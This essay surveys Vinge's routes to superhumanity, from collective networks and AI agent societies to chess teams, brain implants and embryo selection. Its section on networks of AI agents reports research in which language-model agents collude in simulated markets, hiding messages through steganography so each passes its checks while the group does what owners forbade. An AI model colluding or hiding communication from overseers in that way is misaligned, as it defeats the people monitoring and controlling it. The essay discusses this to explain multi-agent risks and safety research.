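Bostrom considered that possibility separately, under the heading of networks and organizations. He defined collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any existing cognitive system in many general domains. In his account, such a system is limited by its members' ability, the overhead of communication between them, and organizational distortions such as status games and concealed information. Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might improve its forecasts,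 and reliable lie detectors might reduce deception. He thought improved networks might eventually become weakly superintelligent, but would more probably raise humanity's ability to solve problems gradually and so help it reach other kinds of superintelligence.

Bostrom's definition sets a higher bar than Vinge's, which required only intelligence greater than any person's. Bostrom's comparison includes every current cognitive system, and he was willing to count firms, countries and even humankind as such systems, so a network would also have to vastly outperform today's organizations. The economist Glen Weyl argued, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), that superintelligence is "already all around us" in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, which can do things that individuals cannot. If these meet Vinge's definition, superhuman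 intelligence has existed for thousands of years without bringing on a Singularity.

In *SRG 4*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant doubted that organizations could become much more superintelligent than they already were. Another replied that a team of people with better and better weak AI had no upper limit. A third pointed out that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. Vinge had already written in his July 2010 notes that the human side of a network is limited to a few billion people, while the machine side has "a lot more headroom". As the machines improve, a network of people and computers may therefore become an AI system that still includes some people.

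### Heylighen's global brain

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen built a research program around the idea that people and machines form one intelligence. He defines the global brain as the distributed intelligence that emerges from all human and technological agents as they interact over the Internet. It acts as a nervous system for a "social superorganism", a society whose parts are themselves organisms. His history of the idea, *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, describes a network that makes decisions, solves problems and learns new connections, with no person, organization or machine in control.

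Heylighen rejects the single-machine picture, arguing that an isolated machine could not become superhumanly intelligent. In *A brain in a vat cannot break out*, Heylighen (2012) replied to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed a Singularity produced by AI that amplifies itself. Heylighen argues that intelligence depends on constant, high-bandwidth interaction between a body and the outside world, which a closed system lacks. He concluded that superhuman intelligence can emerge "only in a distributed fashion", in a self-organizing network of people, computers and other technologies. In *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, Heylighen (2013) repeated the claim and expected the resulting intelligence to be spread across all people and artifacts.

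Heylighen's argument shows at most that a superhuman intelligence must be connected to the world. If intelligence needs rich contact with the world, an isolated mind will fail, but an AI with cameras, robots, laboratory instruments and an Internet connection is not isolated. He needs a further reason to conclude that a superhuman intelligence must also include people, or that no single system could make all the connections it needs.

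*Dialogue 11.1* (2015), a published reply to a paper about a benevolent global brain, praised the author for making the scenario plausible but found no strong argument that it was likely. The respondent thought individual AI systems might become superintelligent and dominant before a flourishing global brain had time to emerge. Supporters have continued the program. Last (2020), in *Global Brain*, presented it as the foundation of a "distributed singularity" that might lead to more intelligence, cooperation and abundance. Vinge was much less optimistic and thought group minds could be malignant. Bostrom had also warned that nothing in the definition of collective superintelligence implies that a more intelligent society is wiser or "necessarily better off".

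### What groups can already do

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists several good reasons why groups can outperform individuals. Teaching someone a task is often easier than letting them work it out alone, so knowledge spreads quickly within a group. People with different skills can make things that none could make alone; even a pencil depends on many trades. Members can also propose different solutions and catch one another's errors. These gains do not grow in proportion to the number of people, partly because coordination takes work. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred form 4,950.

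A crowd avoids most of that overhead if its members can vote without having to talk. Voting works well for questions that most people can already answer. Suppose volunteers sort pictures into two classes and each is right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of 21 volunteers is right about 97 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70 percent of the time. On a question where each volunteer is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of 21 is right about 17 percent of the time, so consulting more people makes the result worse.

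This fits an example Vinge gave at the 2012 summit. He said astronomers were among the first to ask the public to recognize patterns in very large sets of data, and that some projects organizers had expected to take a year were finished within a hundred hours. That is nearly 90 times faster than planned. However, each member of the crowd could do the task alone, and only the number of pictures made the whole job too much for one person. The gain was in speed, so it resembles what Vinge called weak superhumanity.

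His other example was Foldit, an online game in which players work out how proteins fold. Vinge said it had turned up a relatively small number of people who were better at this than trained molecular biologists, even though some of them had no biological training. The network's main contribution was to find these people, and the skill was their own. Foldit therefore shows that a network can locate the right person for a problem more clearly than it shows that a group can think something no person could. Vinge offered both cases as illustrations in a talk and gave no controlled comparison between the crowd and a team of professionals with the same time and tools.

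### Networks of AI agents

In 2025 and 2026 the idea of intelligence in a network returned, with AI agents in place of most of the people. These agents are programs built on large language models that can use tools, carry out tasks and communicate with one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how groups of them might fail. Agents may miscoordinate when they share a goal, come into conflict when their goals differ, or collude in markets and other places where people want them to compete. The report lists seven factors that can contribute to these failures. One is "emergent agency", in which systems that are harmless separately combine into something with goals or capabilities that none of them had.

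Hammond and colleagues argued that testing AI systems one at a time, as most safety work does, is not enough. Two agents may each do what their owners want and still come into conflict, because the owners' interests differ. An error that is tolerable in one agent can compound as it passes through a network. They thought researchers had paid little attention to such risks partly because advanced multi-agent systems were still rare and partly because nobody had worked out how to make even one agent safe. *The AI risk repository* (2024) has a category for agents that "may be individually safe but collectively dangerous".

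Collusion shows how this could happen without any agent becoming more capable. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of language models that collude in simulated markets, notes that agents may coordinate secretly through steganography, hiding messages inside innocent-looking text. Each agent could then pass its individual checks while the group did what their owners had forbidden. The study also describes how hard it is to distinguish harmful collusion from useful cooperation and to decide which agent is responsible. These are problems of control, though, and a group of colluding agents need not be more intelligent than its members.

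Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) made the stronger claim about intelligence in *Distributional AGI Safety*. Their "patchwork AGI hypothesis" holds that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task people can routinely do, may first appear in a group of agents that individually fall short of it. They begin by noting that current models can reason at PhD level on some hard problems but make embarrassing mistakes on easier ones. In their account, developers turn agents into specialists by giving them different tools and instructions. Shared communication protocols let the agents find one another and exchange work, and an orchestrator agent divides up tasks and sends each piece to whichever agent does it best.

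Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial report. One agent delegates the search for news and company filings to a second. A third extracts the figures, a fourth writes code to analyze trends, and the first combines the results. The group can produce a report that no member could produce alone. But this may only reflect how the developers distributed the tools, and a single agent with search, document and coding tools might write the same report. For the example to support the hypothesis, combinations like this would have to together cover enough kinds of task to amount to general intelligence. Tomašev and colleagues present this as a possibility but have not demonstrated it.

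Their economic argument does not depend on what a single agent could do. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses use cheaper models that are good enough, and demand creates a large population of specialists. The network stays sparse if connecting agents remains expensive, but it could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it if common standards make connecting them nearly free. Newer models have weakened one part of the argument from uneven ability. The 2025 paper put most models' time horizon, the length of software task they can complete, at under three hours. By November 2026 the evaluator METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, was reporting horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. With longer horizons, a single agent can finish more jobs, so users less often need to divide a job among several agents, although doing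 so may still be cheaper or faster.

Eric Drexler, whose plan to confine superhuman machines Vinge rejected in 1993, had proposed a similar idea in 2019. He argued that superintelligent capabilities were more likely to come from many coordinated AI services, each limited to its own task, than from one agent.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose that agents trade inside a controlled market, separated from the open Internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and that people check the agents' outputs before they affect the outside world. They would add safety checks on each agent, monitoring of the whole network and regulation. Vinge's argument about competition applies here too, since agents that can act directly in the real economy are worth more to their owners than agents that must wait for a person's approval. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) draws on the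 patchwork hypothesis in its plan for governing agent economies, and points out that verifying the safety of each agent does not ensure the safety of the system.

A patchwork AGI might be as hard to recognize as Vinge's Internet scenario. Tomašev and colleagues think it may have no clear moment of arrival. They suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters with heavy traffic between them. This is more than Vinge offered for group minds, and investigators could in principle do it because agents' messages leave records. A patchwork AGI might also emerge suddenly if a new orchestrator assigned tasks better.

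People play a much smaller role in these networks than in the one Vinge described. His users were part of the superhuman intelligence, and in 2012 he expected it to be the first mover because of them. In a patchwork AGI, people might orchestrate and verify the agents' work, or the agents might hire them for narrow tasks such as physical labor. Tomašev and colleagues would still call the second arrangement a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, as long as the agents alone set the objectives. Digital Gaia is closer to a patchwork AGI because it also consists of machines, but Vinge said its devices were "not especially smart", whereas a language-model agent can already do skilled work by itself.

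A network without users inside it is not limited to a few billion human minds, the limit Vinge noted in 2010. His reasons for trusting a network also no longer apply, since he thought the first mover would be profoundly human and could guide the others. Weyl similarly argued that digital systems in general become dangerous when separated from people, because they no longer get the feedback that keeps them stable. But people remain outside such a network, where they can at least try to confine it or switch it off.

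## Interfaces between people and computers

In Vinge's third route, the user of a close enough computer interface would become superhumanly intelligent, with the computer as part of how that person thinks. This differs from a network, which can produce an intelligence that does not include its users. Others had worked on the idea of such an interface for almost forty years before Vinge's essay.

### Amplifying intellect before 1993

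The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby ended *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) with a short section called "Amplifying intelligence". He had observed that most amplifiers do not enlarge what goes into them. A crane driver's effort only moves a control handle, while coal or oil supplies the power that lifts the load. Ashby thought a crane designer would be right to deny that any real amplification takes place, but that it is also real enough for someone with a ship to load.

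He applied this to thought by treating problem solving as selection. Solving most puzzles means picking one item out of a set, and intelligence tests largely measure how well people do this. Since selection can be amplified, he argued, so can intelligence. He had already shown how much a few good choices can achieve by imagining a search for one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ in the visible universe. A machine that tested a million atoms a second would take far too many centuries to be practical. A person who could ask one question a second, each time learning which half of the remaining atoms contained the right one, would finish in just over four minutes, after about 243 questions. A person can therefore direct an enormous search with very little input, provided that something else can sort the possibilities into useful groups.

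In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider asked which parts of a scientist's work a computer could take over. He had recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours putting six experimenters' results into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted from them. If a computer had done all his preparation instantly, he would have worked almost seven times faster. To speed him up further, it would have had to take over some of the remaining 15 percent.

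Licklider expected people to set the goals, suggest hypotheses and judge the results, "at least in the early years". He conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though Licklider added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. He regarded amplification as a stage on the way to AI that might last a long time.

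The engineer Douglas Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), credited Ashby with the term "intelligence amplification" and adopted it after some hesitation. In his account, the amplified intelligence belongs to a whole system of a trained person, language, methods and tools. He did not expect the person's native intelligence to increase. A change to one part of the system can alter all the others. To illustrate this with a worse tool, his group tied a pencil to a brick and found that they wrote more slowly and less precisely. He thought a civilization with only such pencils would have kept different records and done less written calculation and argument.

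Vinge later said that his early thinking came from ideas that Licklider, Ashby and Good had put into circulation. He planned "Bookworm, Run!", his story about a chimpanzee with a computer link, in 1962, when he was a high school senior. He recalled in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that he had wanted to write about the first man with such a link, but his younger sister found everything except the chimpanzee dull.

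In the story, a technical mistake leaves the chimpanzee, Norman, connected to the US government's central files. Over six weeks he extracts everything in them, almost 10¹⁵ bits. At first the data hinders him more than it helps. When he needs a password, he gets too many cross-references and has to shut them out. But he improves with practice, and within six hours of escaping he has evaded an army and found a spy ring that the government had missed. The general who hunts him wants to ban the technique, because nobody could outthink a person who had it. But he decides that his side must connect a person first when he learns that the Soviets have wired a dog to a computer and that one of their leaders intends to be next.

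Vinge never wrote the story about the human hero. When he tried something similar, the editor John W. Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge traced his idea of the Singularity to this difficulty, which he first encountered while writing about an amplified person rather than a thinking machine.

### Why Vinge thought amplification was easier

Vinge thought amplification was easier because it starts with a mind that already sees, speaks and learns, and only has to add what that mind lacks. He cited two biological precedents: Lynn Margulis's argument that partnerships between organisms drive evolution, and the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that biological life began as an adjunct to a more primitive life based on growing crystals.

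In Cairns-Smith's theory, organic life eventually replaced the crystals, which makes the theory an awkward precedent for a partnership between people and computers. It better fits a future in which computers start as aids and eventually replace people.

AI researchers also needed less understanding of the mind than Vinge expected. Engineers trained large language models on vast amounts of human writing without a theory of how the brain produces it. Imitating that writing gave them much of the benefit of what evolution had already solved, so amplifying human intelligence had a smaller head start over AI than Vinge thought.

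A head start also does not determine how far a route can go. Licklider's record suggests that removing the clerical work would make a scientist several times faster, which is useful but well short of what Vinge meant by superhuman. This route can go further only if the computer does some of the thinking.

### Cooperation through screens

Several of Vinge's proposals needed only a screen and better software. One was to involve people in work usually left to machines, such as hill climbing, in which a program looks for the best solution by repeatedly making small changes that improve the current one. Such a search can get stuck on a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere, and with hundreds of variables nobody can visualize the possibilities. Vinge thought good displays and controls might let a person's intuition guide the search.

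Vinge wanted a similar merging of abilities in art, and praised the work of Karl Sims, whose programs generated images and forms, let a person choose among them, and then produced variations on the chosen ones. This is close to Ashby's idea of amplified selection, because the person uses taste to select from the possibilities the computer generates. Vinge also complained that decision support systems, programs that advised managers, were too much like oracles. He thought the user should guide the program as much as the program informed the user. He also wanted interfaces that did not tie people to a desk, though he noted that companies already had commercial reasons to build those.

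Vinge's proposal for chess was the easiest to test. Programs in 1993 could beat almost all human players, and he asked how a person might use that power "to get something even better". He suggested that tournaments admit teams of humans and computers, which might help research on intelligence amplification as computer entrants had helped research on AI. By 2012, he reported that this had happened.

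### Human-computer chess from 1998

In June 1998 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player using a computer. They drew 3–3. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers, so computer help seems to have canceled much of his advantage, though six games are weak evidence.

In the largest experiment, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online "freestyle" chess tournaments in 2005–2008 that let people use computers without restriction. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player who worked well with computers could beat a strong player who worked with them less well.

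The computer scientist Ken Regan measured how well these teams played in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013). He compared 850 freestyle performances with almost as many by engines (chess programs) playing alone in the same years, and used a newer engine to evaluate the moves. The teams had 85 of the top 100 performances when he ranked them by how often they chose the newer engine's top move. When he ranked them by the average size of their errors, the teams did slightly worse than the engines. Many of the engine games also allowed more thinking time than the freestyle games, which would have helped the engines. On this evidence, people still added something in 2008, mostly by finding the best move more often.

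Teams of humans and computers had probably stopped outperforming chess engines in timed play by 2017. Engines reportedly took the first two places in that year's Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament, and the best mixed team came third. One tournament is not conclusive, but this one compared teams and engines directly because both took part.

People may have contributed for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the rules allow engines. Edwards (2023), who won the 32nd world championship, insisted in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* that powerful machines alone had not won it for him. In a 2017 tournament he prepared a bishop move that his computers rejected for days because it appeared to lose a piece. When he started their analysis four moves later, from the sacrifice he had in mind, they evaluated the position as winning for him.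 He knew where to start the analysis because he had written a book about that type of sacrifice. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* also describes opening research as a collaboration between player and engine.

The results of Edwards's championship suggest a smaller role for human skill. Of its 136 games, 119 were draws, and a single player lost 13 of the other 17. In one of Edwards's two wins, his opponent simply gave away a knight. The three victories he offers as examples of human planning come from events that began between 2014 and 2017. The three games he shows from the final, which began in 2020, are all draws, and he says the computer played a major role in them. In the next championship final, which began in 2022, the first 126 games to finish were all draws.

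By the early 2020s, the human contribution to results had therefore become too small to see, even when players had days to think. The draws do not prove that people contributed nothing, because two excellent teams would draw most of their games whether or not the people in them were helping. Nobody seems to have tested this by entering an unaided engine on equally good hardware. Also, if perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a team that already draws with everyone has almost nothing left to gain. People might remain useful for longer in work that has no such limit.

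### Trials of people working with AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. Combining them improved on the better of the two when that was the person, but reduced performance when it was the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Creative tasks, such as writing text, looked more promising, but few of the experiments covered them.

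A person working with a more accurate AI can do worse than the AI alone. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90 percent of the time and a person 70 percent, and their errors are independent. They are both right 63 percent of the time and disagree 34 percent of the time. If the person settles disagreements by tossing a coin, the pair is right 80 percent of the time, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI. If the person always accepts the AI's answer, the pair is right 90 percent of the time. To beat that, the person must recognize when the AI is wrong, which becomes harder as its mistakes become rarer and subtler.

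The systems in those experiments are now very old, and most were much weaker than current models, but trials with language models have found the same pattern in medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 barely benefited from it, with a median score of 76 percent against 74 percent for those with conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

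A better procedure recovered much of the loss. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians and an AI assess cases separately, then had the AI write a synthesis noting where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who used this method scored 82 percent when they gave the first opinion and 85 percent when the AI did, compared with 75 percent for those using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90 percent, which was not statistically significantly different from the teams' scores. This supports Kasparov's point about how people work with computers, but even with the best procedure, the clinicians did not outperform the AI.

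In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations. Language models given the full descriptions identified relevant conditions in about 95 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than a control group that used whatever sources it liked. The users often left out important details or failed to pick out the right suggestion from the answers. Vinge had asked for systems in which users guide the program, but in this trial poor guidance lost most of the models' accuracy.

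These trials all test diagnosis, where someone already knows the right answer. They are weaker evidence about open-ended research, where a person might choose a better problem or notice that an approach isn't working.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. This is the kind of joint problem solving that Vinge proposed, applied to one of the hardest problems available.

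Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By this account, the human contribution shrank before the work was finished.

Computers also checked the proof, which was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Someone who read one line every five seconds for eight hours a day would need about eight years to finish it. The communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed within days and would take about two weeks to read at the same pace. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with his own computer checks, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann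 Hypothesis* (2026).

A single project cannot show how much the early guidance mattered. Without it, Claude might still have found the approach, or might have spent the same effort on something hopeless. Still, Alpöge's description fits Licklider's forecast quite well. Licklider expected people to set goals and guide the general line of thought, and machines to take over more of the rest.

### Direct links to the brain

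Vinge's other proposals connected computers directly to the nervous system. He began with artificial limbs, because engineers could already make devices that passed signals between nerves and silicon. He then suggested that a link into the brain might work at a low data rate. He thought the brain was flexible enough to learn to use such a link, so surgeons might not have to choose the exact neurons. Even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who could otherwise only choose from menus.

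His faster proposal was to plug into the optic nerve, which he thought could carry about a million bits per second. That would require detailed knowledge of how vision works and an enormous web of very precisely placed electrodes.

Both figures are high compared with ordinary communication. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, measured speech in 17 languages and found that it carries about 39 bits per second. Languages that are spoken faster carry less information per syllable, so the rates are similar. Vinge's "crude" link would be more than twice as fast as talking. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, looked at tasks from typing to memory contests and estimated that people act on only about 10 bits per second.

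Implants have not reached that speed in people. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface for speech and cursor control* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys control of the muscles. Electrodes in his brain picked up his attempts to speak, and a computer turned them into words. He used the system at home for more than 4,800 hours and produced about 237,000 sentences, at about 56 words a minute. At roughly ten bits a word, that is 9 bits per second. Jude and colleagues (2025) decoded attempted finger movements on an imaginary keyboard and reached 22 words a minute.

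These systems restore a lost ability, and their speed depends on how fast the user can attempt to speak or type. Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, with up to 74 percent accuracy from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Imagining speech takes less effort than attempting it, but the user still has to think in words, one after another.

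In 2025, the company Paradromics reported a rate of more than 200 bits per second in tests on sheep. Its engineers played sequences of tones to the sheep and identified the tones from the animals' brain activity. This shows that the electrodes can carry information at twice Vinge's lower rate, but not that an animal or a person could deliberately send it that fast.

| Channel | Approximate bits per second |
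|---|---|
| Speech implant at 56 words a minute | 9 |
| Deliberate human action | 10 |
| Ordinary speech | 39 |
| Vinge's crude link | 100 |
| Paradromics device in sheep | more than 200 |
| Vinge's optic nerve link | 1,000,000 |

A link through the optic nerve would use the same pathway as the eyes, so the user would have to give up some ordinary sight to make room for it. A healthy person can already send data down that pathway by looking at a screen. To gain anything over a screen, the user would need a high-bandwidth channel in addition to the existing ones, a problem Vinge called "vastly more intractable".

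The brain has no machinery to interpret such a channel. Signals from the eyes go to regions that have developed along with the eyes since before birth, but a new grid of electrodes would send signals into tissue that already does something else. Vinge wrote that just sticking a grid into a brain "certainly won't do it". He suggested installing it while the brain was still forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos that might eventually produce animals with additional senses and "interesting intellectual abilities". The interface route would then depend on brain development, which would make it almost as slow as biological enhancement.

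### Bostrom's objections to implants

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom examined brain-computer interfaces as one of several paths to superintelligence and thought they were unlikely to produce it. Surgery brings risks of infection, bleeding and displaced electrodes, which a paralyzed patient may accept but a healthy person probably would not. Most of the benefits are also available without surgery. People can search the Internet on a screen, and their eyes already take in about ten million bits per second, according to an estimate Bostrom cited.

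Bostrom's main objection is that thought is limited by how fast the brain can interpret information, not by how fast information reaches it. To think faster, a person would need to upgrade all the machinery that does the interpreting, which is nearly the whole brain. Bostrom called this a "whole brain prosthesis" and pointed out that it would amount to artificial general intelligence, which would not need to be implanted in a person.

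He was just as doubtful about linking brains to one another. Computers can exchange files because they share standard formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing ideas. A pattern of activity that means "grandmother" in one brain would mean nothing in another, so a device would have to translate between the two, as words already do, though slowly.

His objection about surgery may weaken as implants become safer. His point about interpretation is much harder to answer, and Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second supports it. That rate is far below what the senses take in, so most of the delay must be inside the brain.

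The best reply is that the brain's two halves, which communicate through hundreds of millions of fibers, learn to use each other's signals as they grow, without being given a standard format. If an artificial device were present from early in life, the brain might learn to work with it too, as Vinge assumed when he proposed experiments on embryos. Cochlear implants provide some support for this. They replace the inner ear's normal signal with a much cruder one from at most about two dozen electrodes, yet deaf children who receive them early often learn to understand speech. But the implants use an existing pathway, so they don't show that the brain could learn to use an additional one.

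This reply makes a close union of brain and machine more plausible, but not fast. The first users would need many years to grow up with their implants. The device would also have to do a large share of the thinking, so it would be a capable AI before anyone connected it to a brain. The human would then be the part that was hard to improve. Brundage (2015) noted in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, that Bostrom thought digital minds would have "enormous" advantages over biological ones, partly because people could copy and edit them and expand their memory.

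Interfaces would matter more if AI stopped improving. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested that AI might hit a wall of complexity that also limits human minds. Computers would then be about as smart as people but have quicker access to knowledge. Bengio thought individual people might also have that access by then, since search engines already provide a slower version of it. A good interface could therefore remove the computer's main advantage. AI has advanced a long way since 2015 without hitting such a wall.

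### A superhuman person or a superhuman tool

Vinge's condition for the third route was that users "may reasonably be considered" superhumanly intelligent. In 2012 he made this a little more exact by defining an "extreme" user interface as one that would add little to a person's size and respond as quickly and conveniently as the user's own mental faculties. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers had proposed something similar in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything down in a notebook, and argued that the notebook is part of his memory because he always carries it, consults it easily and trusts what he finds there. On either view, an AI that someone could consult instantly might become part of that person's mind without surgery.

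A close link to a computer is not enough to make a person's intelligence superhuman. Suppose a chess player wears an earpiece that relays an engine's moves. The link is quick, convenient and trusted, and the player would beat any unaided human. But the engine would play just as well with nobody listening, so it would be odd to say that the player had become a superhuman chess mind.

A better test compares the pair with the person alone and the machine alone. If the pair outperforms both, the person contributes to the superhuman result. If the machine does as well by itself, the person is using a superhuman tool, however close the connection. To satisfy Vinge's definition, the pair would have to pass this test across a wide range of intellectual work. By 2008 freestyle teams were close to passing it in chess. The medical teams had not passed it in diagnosis. Mathematicians working with AI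 in 2026 may pass it while choosing an approach but no longer pass it by the time they finish.

This test's main weakness is that it leaves out goals. Vinge liked the writer David Brin's division of labor, in which machines supply the processing and people supply what they have always been best at, "wanting things". A machine alone might solve a problem well but have no reason to choose it. The person who chooses the problem has power over the result, which matters a great deal to anyone else it affects. But wanting something is different from being able to work out how to get it, so someone who directs a brilliant machine may have superhuman power but ordinary human intelligence.

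Norman, the chimpanzee in "Bookworm, Run!", is a better candidate for a single superhuman mind. Soldiers fire a gas that makes people obey orders, but it affects only the part of him that is physically present, and he keeps enough initiative to escape. When he runs out of range of his computer, his thoughts break up into map coordinates, scraps of fiction and strings of digits. The story gives no sign that either the chimpanzee or the computer could have planned the escape alone.

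## Biological improvement of human intelligence

Vinge's fourth route would change the brain itself, but his essay gives it only one line. The closest he came to a method was proposing experiments that would give the developing brains of animal embryos access to simulated neural structures. This is closer to an implant than to biological improvement, and Vinge did not expect it to amplify intelligence in the first years of the research.

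Vinge also cited Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" (1983) to illustrate major changes that take only hours. Bear's hero makes his own white blood cells intelligent, and they redesign him. Cells can reproduce in less than a day, but people need twenty years or more, and that delay limits most methods later authors proposed.

The simplest of these methods are medical. In the *SRG 4* reading group, one participant put the average gain from treating iodine deficiency at 3 to 4 IQ points. Another estimated that falling lead exposure had added perhaps 5 points to American teenagers' scores between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. Average scores also rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, for reasons researchers still dispute. But better food and less lead mostly prevent damage, so they raise the average without producing anyone beyond the existing human range. Bostrom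 did not expect much from drugs either, but he thought genetic methods might eventually produce a population whose average member was more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

### How embryo selection works

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, estimated how far parents could raise their children's intelligence by choosing among embryos. Carl Shulman co-wrote the paper while he was a research fellow at MIRI, according to MIRI's *New Paper* (2013). The procedure adds genetic testing to ordinary in vitro fertilization (IVF):

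1. Doctors give a woman hormones, collect her eggs and fertilize them in a laboratory.
2. Several days later, they remove a few cells from each embryo.
3. The laboratory reads the DNA in those cells at many places where people commonly differ.
4. A program computes a "polygenic score" for each embryo. It counts the copies of each relevant genetic variant, multiplies each count by a weight, and adds up the results.
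5. Doctors transfer the embryo with the highest score to the womb. If no pregnancy follows, they try the next one.

The weights come from studies that compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. Each variant has a tiny effect, so a score must add up thousands of them to be useful.

The average gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

expected gain = E(n) × r × s

where E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, n is the number of embryos, r is the correlation between the score and the trait within families, and s is the standard deviation of the trait within families. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the whole population. About half the variance lies within families, so s is 15/√2, or about 10.6. For ten embryos, E(n) is 1.54. If r is 0.3, the expected gain is 1.54 × 0.3 × 10.6, or about 5 IQ points. That would move a child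 from the middle of the population to about the 63rd percentile.

Shulman and Bostrom calculated larger gains because they assumed a much better predictor. In a simulation of 10 million couples, discussed in the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they set the standard deviation of predicted IQ among a couple's embryos at 7.5 points. This figure replaces r × s in the formula, so r would be about 0.71. A score would reach that level if it captured common variants responsible for half of all variation in IQ. Using such a score to select the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 points on average.

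Real predictors are much weaker. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, tested one on 919 young Greek men and found that it explained 4.3 percent of the variance in cognitive ability. They paired the men's genomes at random to simulate 500 couples with ten embryos each. Choosing the highest-scoring embryo gained about 3 IQ points on average, or about 2.5 with five embryos, a typical number for one IVF cycle.

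In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, Sasha Gusev estimated that current polygenic scores explain 4.9 percent of the variance in IQ. Using a large study of siblings, he estimated that even an ideal score of this type could explain only 14 percent within families. With such a score, the best of ten embryos would gain about 6 IQ points, less than the 8 points by which one person's results typically differ between two tests taken within a month.

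The formula gives these average gains, in IQ points:

| Embryos | E(n) | Score explains 4.9% | Score explains 14% | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 10.0 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.6 | 12.9 | 24.3 |

Selecting the best of a thousand embryos instead of the best of ten only about doubles the gain. A more accurate polygenic score helps more, since the gain rises in proportion to r, the score's correlation with intelligence.

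Shulman and Bostrom's assumption was reasonable in 2014, when a study of adults suggested that common variants accounted for about half the variation in fluid intelligence. Studies of siblings have since given lower figures. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by members of the Karavani team, explains that some of a score's apparent accuracy comes from identifying a person's ancestry or the kind of home the parents provide. Siblings share both, so neither helps to choose between embryos. The 14 percent limit could rise if scores included rare variants, which also affect intelligence. Current scores use only common ones.

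The result for a particular child is also very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues calculated that even a predictor that captured all genetic influence on IQ would leave a margin of 13 to 19 points either way. They also examined height in real families with an average of ten grown children. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of these families.

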